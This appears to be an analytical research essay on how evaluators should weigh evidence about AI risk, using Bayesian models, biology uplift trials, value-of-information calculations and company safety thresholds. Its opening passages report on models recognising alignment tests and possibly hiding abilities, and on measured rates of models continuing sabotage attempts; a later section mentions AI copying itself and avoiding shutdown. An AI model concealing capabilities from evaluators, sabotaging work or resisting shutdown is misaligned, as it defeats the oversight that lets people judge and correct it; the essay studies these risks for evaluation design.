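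Models already often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the one that METR researchers reviewed, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. None of this proves that the models hid anything. A model can notice a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, but evaluators then need some other reason to believe that it did.

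Repeating the test may not help, because extra campaigns can rule out bad luck but not concealment. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model that hides nothing, and never against a safe one. Five failed campaigns would have a likelihood ratio of 0.00001. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model recognises every campaign and always hides its ability. One failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. Five give 0.20001, and further campaigns can never push it below 0.2. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was dangerous could never get below about 17%.

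Results from other models offer a partial check on a null result. In AISI's tests of whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively did so, while Mythos Preview did in 7% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The null result for Opus 4.7 is more informative because the same test detected the behaviour in related models. AISI still advises caution because models are increasingly aware of evaluations and its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. If Opus 4.7 were better than the others at recognising the test, the comparison would make its null result look more informative than it is.

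An uplift trial is probably less exposed to concealment, because its participants ask about real work in their own words over many weeks, as ordinary users do. The main threat to a trial is that its conditions may differ from those that matter outside it.

### Trust in the method

Even perfect performance on a test implies nothing about other conditions without an assumption linking them to the test. If all the harm comes from a kind of request that the test leaves out, the harm rate can be zero in the test and high in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users, and finds that the prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble the queries. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the prompts differ from what real attackers write, because no large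 public collection of real attacks exists.

The random-effects model described earlier gives each study its own bias, and these biases tend to average out as studies accumulate. Studies that use the same method may share a bias, however, and then repetition doesn't remove it. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore label each study with its method. In their labelled random-effects model, study t gives an estimate

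yₜ ~ N(θ + γ + bₜ, σₜ²), with γ ~ N(0, κ²) and bₜ ~ N(0, τ²)

where γ is the bias common to every study with that label, and bₜ is the study's own bias as before. (Here τ is again the typical size of those biases, not a likelihood ratio.) The new quantity is κ, which expresses how large a community thinks the method's bias could be. However many studies use a method, together they can never count for more than a single study with a standard error of κ.

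Their minimum-wage example shows how this affects a study's influence. By the late 1980s, economists had come to doubt the national time-series data suggesting that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Card and Krueger compared employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with employment just across the border in Pennsylvania. Mikhaeil and colleagues represent opinion before that study as a prior of about N(−0.15, 0.31) for the elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. They set κ at 0.3 for each earlier method in the new literature and at 0.05 for the border comparison.

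With those values, unlimited data from one of the earlier methods could reduce the standard deviation only from 0.31 to 0.21, while a single border study without sampling error could reduce it to 0.05. This difference explains how Card and Krueger's study could be so influential when it was published, even though its weight in a conventional meta-analysis is only 15%, the second smallest of six. The study combined a surprising estimate with a method that people trusted.

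The conclusion depends on κ. Mikhaeil and colleagues show that the study's influence shrinks as κ for the border comparison grows. The data cannot determine κ, because if every study using a method overestimated the effect by the same amount, their results would look the same as if the true effect were larger. Researchers therefore have to judge the method on other grounds and report how the conclusion changes under different judgements.

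### Benchmarks, computer-based tasks and the laboratory

AI evaluators face such a judgement about biology. For years, developers could point to benchmarks on which models did worse than experts as a reason to think the risk was low. According to METR, models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so developers can no longer make that argument. But the laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices.

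*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* falls between the two methods, since it tested people, but only on computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had that background and could program, took on longer coding and analysis tasks, usually one each. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without it. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

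In one of the eight task sets, a long virology task, people scored lower with AI (53%) than without it (58%). The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, so they only had to interpret it, but the AI systems did not have that paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it is a reason to suspect that much of the gain in the other task sets came from finding information. The study leaves open how far its results transfer to laboratory work, where people also have to carry out the procedure correctly.

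We can apply the labelled model to these conflicting results. Let θ be the logarithm of the factor by which mid-2025 AI multiplies novices' success at real laboratory work. The computer-based study found a ratio of about 3.4, which gives an estimate of 1.22. Its confidence interval converts roughly to a standard error of 0.2. The laboratory trial's estimate is −0.24, with a standard error of 0.61. Suppose a reader starts from N(0, 1) and learns of the computer-based study first, then the trial. For simplicity, κ covers all the bias in each study.

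| κ, computer-based study | κ, laboratory trial | Belief after both | Central estimate of the factor | W2 from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | N(1.04, 0.19) | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.3 | N(0.16, 0.49) | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | N(0.37, 0.61) | 1.4 | 0.25 |

A reader who takes both studies at face value barely changes their belief after the trial, because the computer-based study is three times as precise. A reader who doubts that computer tasks predict laboratory work gives the trial more than twice the weight of the other study, and their belief moves almost four times as far. Every row uses the same data. The second reader's position seems the most reasonable, since the trial measured laboratory work directly, but the value of 0.3 may give the trial too much weight.

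The trial may have understated what AI can do for people outside it. Its result depended on the participants' skill in using the models as well as on the models' abilities. METR notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. In the computer-based study, novices with AI scored 25% on a molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49%, so the novices left much of the available help unused. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

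Other features of the trial push in the opposite direction. Participants received equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the trial switched off safeguards that a real attacker might face. These conditions may have raised success in both groups, so their effect on the ratio is uncertain. Nobody has measured whether the trial's overall bias is upward or downward.

The labelled model assumes that a method is equally likely to be biased in either direction. Someone who is convinced that the trial understates uplift should shift its estimate as well as widen its error. For example, if the second reader thinks the trial's ratio is too low by a factor of 1.5, their central estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.4. A trial in which some participants first practised with AI for several weeks could test that conviction, whereas a second trial of the same design would repeat the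 same bias.

### How results age

Mikhaeil and colleagues assume that the quantity under study does not change, and suggest a dynamic version of their model for cases where it does. AI uplift is one such case, because the trial tested the models available in mid-2025 and developers have since replaced all of them.

Take the reader who adopted the forecasters' prior of N(0.81, 0.7) and ended at N(0.22, 0.46) after the trial. Suppose the logarithm of the uplift has since changed by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances add, so the standard deviation for today's models is

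√(0.46² + 0.5²) = 0.68

which is almost the 0.7 that the reader started with. In terms of certainty, the passage of time has nearly cancelled the trial.

The trial still matters to this reader's view of today's models. Without it, the reader would have had to allow for the same change, and the original standard deviation would have grown from 0.70 to 0.86. The fair comparison is therefore between N(0.81, 0.86) without the trial and N(0.22, 0.68) with it. W2 is 0.62, only slightly less than the 0.64 for the models of 2025, and the normalised W2 falls from 0.92 to 0.72. W2 barely falls because the calculation adds the change to whatever uplift existed in 2025, so a lower estimate for 2025 also lowers the estimate for today.

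That assumption could fail, because novices may get nowhere with advice that is 90% correct and succeed with advice that is 99% correct. A poor result in 2025 would then be weak evidence of how close the models were to being useful. Models also tend to improve over time. If the change is as likely to be down as up, the reader's probability that AI at least doubles the success rate rises from 15% for the 2025 models to 24% for today's. If the reader expects newer models to multiply the old ratio by a further 1.5, the probability is 46%, not far below the 57% from before the trial.

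Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If a trial had found that 2025 models helped novices a great deal, later models would probably help at least as much unless developers added safeguards. A null result in 2025 does not rule out an effect from 2026 models.

Only a new trial could show how large the change has been, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The Los Alamos paper came out in December 2025, several months after the Active Site trial ended, but it tested o1, which is older than the o3 available to Active Site's participants. Evaluators should therefore date evidence by the model tested rather than by when the paper was published.

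Even fast reviews lag behind model development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review gave readers in November some reassurance about the July models, but much less about their successors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

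More frequent trials would help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the logarithm of the uplift drifts by 0.5 a year and every trial is as precise as Active Site's. With one trial a year, the standard deviation of an evaluator's belief would eventually cycle between 0.45 just after each trial and 0.67 just before the next. With two trials a year, it would cycle between 0.40 and 0.54. Even with a perfect trial every six months, it would rise to 0.35 before the next one.

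In the METR post, Righetti proposes running a trial about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover each new model in between. The trials would show which benchmark scores go with real uplift, and the benchmarks would show whether a new model differed enough from those tested to make the last trial out of date. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing several models at once adds little, and researchers could recruit participants continuously as new models appear. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards once a trial finds a problem. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them after the next trial.

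## When a change in belief is large enough to change a decision

Running laboratory trials twice a year makes sense only if the results could change what somebody does. The distance between two sets of beliefs can't show whether they could, because it doesn't depend on what the choices are or how bad a wrong choice would be.

### Two results at the same distance

Suppose the reader with the forecasters' prior runs safety at a company that puts extra safeguards on a model whenever there is more than a 10% chance that AI at least triples novices' success rate. The prior for the logarithm of the risk ratio is N(0.81, 0.7), which makes that chance 34%, so the company starts out with safeguards. The trial moves the reader to N(0.22, 0.46), which lowers the chance to 3%, so the company should drop the safeguards.

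If the trial had been equally surprising in the other direction, with a risk ratio of about 6.4, the reader's belief would have moved to N(1.40, 0.46), and the company would have kept its existing safeguards.

| | Prior | Actual result | Mirror-image result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | N(0.81, 0.7) | N(0.22, 0.46) | N(1.40, 0.46) |
| W2 from the prior | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Chance of at least threefold uplift | 34% | 3% | 74% |
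| Safeguards? | Yes | No | Yes |

The mirror-image result changes the probability by more (40 percentage points against 31) but doesn't change the company's decision. The direction of the shift isn't enough to tell whether the decision will change either. If the company's limit were 50% instead of 10%, it would start without safeguards, and only the mirror-image result would change its choice.

### What a result is worth

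The natural way to set a limit of 10% is to compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they would prevent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. As an invented example, suppose someone attempts a biological attack once every 20 years, a success would do $100 billion of damage, and threefold uplift would raise the probability of success by 2 percentage points. The extra harm is then 0.05 × 0.02 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. If safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent all of that harm, they are worthwhile when the chance of threefold uplift is above 10%. This calculation assumes for simplicity that any smaller uplift is harmless.

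Before the trial, releasing the model without safeguards would cost an expected $34 million a year, so paying $10 million for safeguards is clearly better. After the trial, the expected harm is $2.8 million, and dropping the safeguards saves $7.2 million. A result that shifted belief equally far in the opposite direction would save nothing, because paying for safeguards would still be the better choice.

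The engineer Ronald Howard showed in 1966 how to value a trial before its result is known. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the result rather than before. It is the average, over all possible results, of the value of news that Frankel and Kamenica define for a single result.

If the forecasters' prior is right about which results are likely, and the standard error is 0.61, as in the real trial, there is a 28.4% chance that the result would bring the probability of threefold uplift below 10%. In those cases the remaining probability would average 3.8%, and dropping the safeguards would save about $6.2 million. In all other cases the company would keep its safeguards and gain nothing. The trial is therefore worth 28.4% of $6.2 million, or about $1.8 million, for a decision that lasts one year. The real trial cost $1.9 million, so on these figures it would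 have nearly paid for itself within a year.

Even perfect knowledge of the uplift would be worth only $6.6 million to this company, because there is a 66% chance that it is spending $10 million on safeguards it does not need. But several companies can use the same published result, so if three of them faced the same choice, the trial would be worth about $5.3 million to them in total. This is a good argument for the pooled funding that METR suggests.

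### How much evidence is enough

We can also work backwards from the costs to the evidence a company should demand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* does this for a reassuring result. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds O₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so the likelihood ratio must be no greater than

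τ = 1/(L × O₀)

In the example, unnecessary safeguards waste $10 million. Leaving them off a dangerous model costs $90 million more than using them, which already accounts for the $10 million the safeguards would cost. L, the ratio of these two losses, is therefore 9. The prior odds of threefold uplift are 0.34/0.66, or 0.52, which gives a τ of 0.22. The trial's result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, well below τ, so it was strong enough to change the decision.

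In the paper's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds. The required ratio is then 0.01. If the model might produce harmful output 1% of the time, and the acceptable rate is half that, 915 clean prompts are enough. If the acceptable rate is still half the harmful rate, the regulator needs 9,204 clean prompts at a harmful rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

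How much evidence the formula requires depends on the prior. Someone with the same cost ratio who starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the model is unsafe needs a likelihood ratio of only 0.99, which two clean prompts would supply if the harm rate is 1%. A developer already confident in its model could therefore satisfy the rule with almost no testing. The paper recommends that developers publish the cost ratio and the prior odds next to the threshold, which would at least expose this. It would be safer still for someone outside the company to set both numbers before the test.

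When no feasible test can reach the required ratio, a run with no harmful responses still puts an upper limit on the harm rate. For 520 independent prompts, that limit is 0.57% with 95% confidence. If a regulator would not tolerate a rate just below this limit, the case for release has to rest on other evidence.

### Near the threshold and far from it

Suppose one reader moves from N(0.52, 0.46) to N(0.22, 0.46), a W2 of 0.3. The chance of threefold uplift falls from 10.4% to 2.8%, and dropping the safeguards saves the company $7.2 million. Another reader shifts further, from N(2.5, 0.46) to N(1.5, 0.46), a W2 of 1.0. The chance falls from over 99% to 81%, which is still too high for the company to drop its safeguards, so the news is worth nothing to it.

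A result that only just crosses the threshold is not worth much either. If the probability falls from 11% to 9%, dropping the safeguards saves an expected $1 million under the new beliefs. Near the threshold, the two choices have almost the same expected cost, so choosing the wrong one costs little on average. Evaluators therefore have little reason to argue over whether the probability is 9% or 11%, and much more reason to argue over whether a study could have moved it to 3%.

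The probability above which safeguards are worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. If threefold uplift would cause $1 billion of extra harm a year instead of $100 million, safeguards are worthwhile above a 1% chance, and the trial's 3% no longer justifies dropping them. The company would then use safeguards anyway, and only about 7% of the possible results from a trial of this size would change that decision. The value of the trial therefore falls from $1.8 million to about $0.4 million, even though the stakes are ten times higher.

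Rare, extreme outcomes can also reverse the ranking of the two mirror-image results. Suppose only a tenfold uplift is dangerous, and it would cause $500 million of extra harm, which makes safeguards worthwhile if its chance is above 2%. Under the prior, the chance is 1.7%, so the company starts without safeguards. The actual result lowers the chance to about 0.0003%, which leaves that decision unchanged. The mirror-image result raises the chance only to 2.5%, because the narrower spread offsets most of the effect of the higher mean, but this much smaller proportional change is enough to make safeguards worthwhile.

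However, the 0.0003% is too low to believe, because it comes from the thin tails of the normal curve and from taking the trial at face value. A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that the trial has no bearing on real attackers cannot lower their estimate below 5% of the original 1.7%, or about 0.08%, whatever the trial finds. This floor would change the decision of a company with a limit of 0.01%, but not of one with a limit of 2%. For the worst outcomes, a decision can depend more on the chance that the evaluation was unsuitable than on what it measured.

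### How safety frameworks treat uncertain results

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds but don't state how likely it must be that a model has crossed one before the company should act. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the biology thresholds of three leading companies. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, applies to models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that help novices create known threats. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale".

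The companies have tended to be cautious at this lower level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High level, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 and CB-1. Both choices make sense if a company thinks missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, but we can't infer from them how much worse the company thinks it is.

Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own uplift trials, people's protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. They warn that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. If we assume a standard error of 0.2 for the logarithm of each ratio, and little prior knowledge, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 was about 32% for the first model and 47% for the second.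 A company that waited for the estimate to pass 2 would in effect act only once that chance passed 50%, which is right only if acting when the true ratio is below 2 is as bad as failing to act when it is above 2.

Anterola and colleagues propose something closer to a decision rule. A common minimum standard for biology would take effect if the simulated ratio of success with AI to success without it exceeded a limit, such as 2, at the 90th percentile, meaning there was more than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. After the Active Site trial, the reader with the forecasters' prior has a 90th percentile of 2.25, so such a rule would still require safeguards despite the null result. The comparison is loose because the proposed rule covers the whole process of an attack and requires uplift at its hardest stages. Anterola and colleagues say the estimates the rule needs do not exist yet, and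 they call it a target rather than a working standard.

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help for threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, in making and using weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Uncertainty has not led the company to declare this threshold crossed. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it changed the threshold's definition. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Such changes make it harder to tell how evidence has affected Anthropic's decisions, since a model can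 end up below a threshold because Anthropic came to believe it was less capable or because the definition changed.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the next judgement depended mostly on the model's failure to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice in exercises with experts and non-experts.

In November, Anthropic concluded from similar evidence that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10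 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

By the graders' estimates, the model saved almost twice as much work as Opus 5.5 had, so opinions of its usefulness should have shifted considerably. The decision stayed the same because the low feasibility scores suggested that the model was still well short of the threshold. This is consistent with value-of-information reasoning, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not say what score would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion and asks for that score. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

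The company could also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic had already adopted protective measures against novel weapons with the previous generation, although it judged that CB-2 had not been crossed. The post argues that companies should formalise this by adding warning levels below the main threshold and committing in advance to the margins that would trigger them. With several levels, a change in belief too small to justify withholding a model could still justify stricter checks on who uses it.

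The cost of safeguards also changes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the safeguards in our example became 85% cheaper and stayed as effective, their cost would fall from $10 million to $1.5 million, and they would be worthwhile above a 1.5% chance of threefold uplift instead of 10%. The trial's result justified dropping the safeguards when they cost $10 million, but it would not justify dropping them at $1.5 million. METR recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. Early use gives developers time to reduce false alarms.

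A company that wanted to publish a probability of harm would need a way to estimate it from test scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which represent a risk as a set of linked variables so that new evidence about one updates the others. Its worked example is phishing, where the variables include how convincing and well targeted the messages are. The approach is harder to apply to biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated modern attacks have been too rare to provide a base rate, so the numbers in such a network would be expert judgements that nobody could check against outcomes.

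### Scoring questions by how much they would change minds

Forecasting researchers already use the value of information to decide which questions are worth asking. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most on average.

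One of the strongest cruxes was whether a dangerous-capability evaluation by METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group thought such a finding quite likely, so they would become less worried if years of progress passed without one.

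Even so, the institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of participants. During the discussion itself, the worried group's median fell only from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

The two groups may not need to close the gap to reach a decision, though. At their final medians, both should support a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, and neither should support one that is worthwhile only above 30%. The disagreement matters for precautions with thresholds in between, and a crux that moves the worried group from 20% to 19% would rarely affect those.

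Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, test whether AI models can find good cruxes. Each model received 293 questions from a prediction market, with some recent news about each, and had to propose a smaller question that would be settled within a 30-day window. The benchmark defines the value of information as the expected fall in entropy:

value = H(p) − E[H(p′)]

where p is the probability of the main event before the crux is settled, p′ is the probability afterwards, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

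Suppose an event has a probability of 20%. A crux has a 25% chance of being answered "yes", which would raise the event's probability to 50%. A "no" would lower it to 10%. The entropy is 0.72 bits before the answer and 0.60 on average afterwards, so the crux is expected to reduce entropy by 0.12 bits. Only one answer actually occurs, and nobody observes what market prices would have been after the other. Dai and colleagues therefore score each crux by the KL divergence between market prices before and after the answer. Averaged over the possible answers, this score equals the expected fall in entropy. In the example, "yes" scores 0.32 bits and "no" scores 0.05, and weighting them by their chances gives 0.12.

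Models with greater general ability proposed better cruxes, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eight models. But even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline of random dates. Newer models have replaced these, so the result may already understate what AI can do. The scores also assume that the crux caused the price change, but other news might have arrived on the same day.

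A score in bits does not measure the value of information for a particular decision. In the example, a company that uses safeguards whenever the probability is above 15% would drop them after a "no". A company with a 5% threshold would keep them after either answer, so the crux has no value for its decision, even though it still scores 0.12 bits. The general score is useful for ranking questions when nobody knows yet which decisions they will affect. Mikhaeil and Green prefer W2 to a measure built around one decision for the same reason.

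### Planning a study by its expected distance

The formula for a study's expected W2 in the section on significance tests, which is Mikhaeil and Green's, becomes simpler in terms of the standard deviations before and after, s₀ and s₁:

E[W2²] = 2s₀(s₀ − s₁)

For the laboratory trial, s₀ is 0.7 and s₁ is 0.46, so the root-mean-square distance is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.24), or 0.58. The actual distance was 0.64, slightly more than the forecasters' prior implied. With twice as many participants, the standard error would fall from 0.61 to 0.43, s₁ would fall to 0.37, and the root-mean-square distance would rise to 0.68.

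Better-suited tasks would have helped more than extra participants. If novices had succeeded as often as the median forecasts predicted, the same number of them would have given a standard error of 0.36 and an expected distance of 0.73. A small pilot that measures how often people succeed without AI may therefore be the best use of a limited budget.

The table compares several designs for the forecasters' prior and the company whose safeguards are worthwhile above 10%. The first row is a precise computer-based test that might be a poor guide to laboratory work. Its assumed bias is 1 on the logarithmic scale, as in the previous section.

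| Design | Standard error, including bias | Expected W2 (root mean square) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based test | 1.02 | 0.41 | $0.5 million |
| Laboratory trial as run | 0.61 | 0.58 | $1.8 million |
| Twice as many participants | 0.43 | 0.68 | $2.8 million |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 0.99 | $6.6 million |

Both measures rank the designs the same way, but value rises much faster than expected distance. The trial has about 1.4 times the expected distance of the computer-based test and more than three times its value, because a weak study seldom moves anyone from 34% to below 10%. Choosing between these designs by distance per dollar would therefore favor cheap, indirect tests too much, at least for this decision.

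### Consensus and dissent

These calculations assume that the community's consensus prior is right about which results are likely. If the consensus is wrong, the field can still learn a lot from a study that looks unpromising under that prior. Mikhaeil and Green therefore distinguish the consensus prior from a "pioneer" prior, held by an expert who has reasons to think the earlier research is biased. A funder can mix the two, giving the pioneer prior a weight w that reflects how credible the expert's reasons are.

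In their example, the consensus is N(3, 1) and the pioneer believes N(0, 3). Suppose a proposed study has a standard error of 1 and the community will interpret its result using the consensus prior. The expected distance (again as a root mean square) is 0.77 if the consensus is right. It is 2.2 if the pioneer is right, because the result will probably be far below what everyone else expects. A funder who gives the two views equal weight should expect 1.65. If the pioneer is right, even a pilot study with a quarter of the participants has an expected distance of 0.94, which is more than the 0.77 expected from the full study if the consensus is right.

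For the laboratory trial, the natural dissenter is the sceptic with the prior N(0, 0.2). The sceptic would have expected the trial to move the forecasters' beliefs by 0.63, which is very close to what happened and only slightly more than the 0.58 the forecasters expected. The difference is small because the trial was noisy and the forecasters were already uncertain. The sceptic would have disagreed with them much more about the decision, giving a 67% chance that the result would lead the company to drop its safeguards, against the forecasters' 28%.

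The weight is open to abuse because the formula rewards bold dissent whether or not there are good reasons for it. A researcher who wants funding therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how far the consensus is from the truth. The funder can ask the dissenter to register a prediction before the study. If the result matches the consensus prediction, the funder can reasonably give that person's next dissent less weight.

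### Several unknowns at once

An evaluation usually measures more than one thing. Helin and colleagues generalise the expected squared distance to any number of unknowns with normal priors:

E[W2²] = 2 Tr(C₀) − 2 Tr[(C₀^½ C₁ C₀^½)^½]

Here C₀ and C₁ are the covariance matrices before and after, which contain the variances and correlations, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one unknown, the formula reduces to Mikhaeil and Green's, 2s₀(s₀ − s₁).

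With one unknown, expected squared W2 ranks designs in the same order as the two standard criteria, expected KL divergence and the remaining variance, because all three depend only on how narrow the posterior will be. With more unknowns, the rankings can differ. Suppose evaluators are equally unsure about uplift on two unrelated tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each. Plan A would reduce the standard deviation to 2 points on one task and leave the other at 10. Plan B would reduce both to 7. The expected squared W2 is 160 for plan A and 120 for plan B, but the remaining variance is 104 for plan A and 98 for plan B. Plan A is better for evaluators who want to change beliefs as much as possible, and plan B is better for those who want the smallest total squared error.

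Helin and colleagues also derive a version that gives the unknowns different weights, so evaluators could count a point of uplift on a dangerous task more heavily than a point on a routine one. Suitable weights bring the measure closer to what a decision-maker cares about, but they cannot represent a threshold, because a task's weight stays the same however close beliefs are to the threshold.

### What the evidence costs

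The computer-based test in the table is worth about $0.5 million to the company. That would cover the cheaper of the two benchmarks in METR's comparison, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million), but not LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Reusing a benchmark spreads its cost over several models, but METR adds that models surpass experts on most biology benchmarks within months. After that, a benchmark can no longer give the reassuring result that would let a company relax its safeguards, and its cost per year of useful life approaches that of a trial.

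Doubling the trial would have been worth about another $1 million to the company in our example. It would have been worthwhile if the extra participants cost less than that, but METR does not report their cost separately.

A study has no value for a decision made before its results arrive. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and the trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The result could have informed later decisions about the tested models' safeguards and successors, but not the models' release. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year, and few teams have the operational skill to run another.
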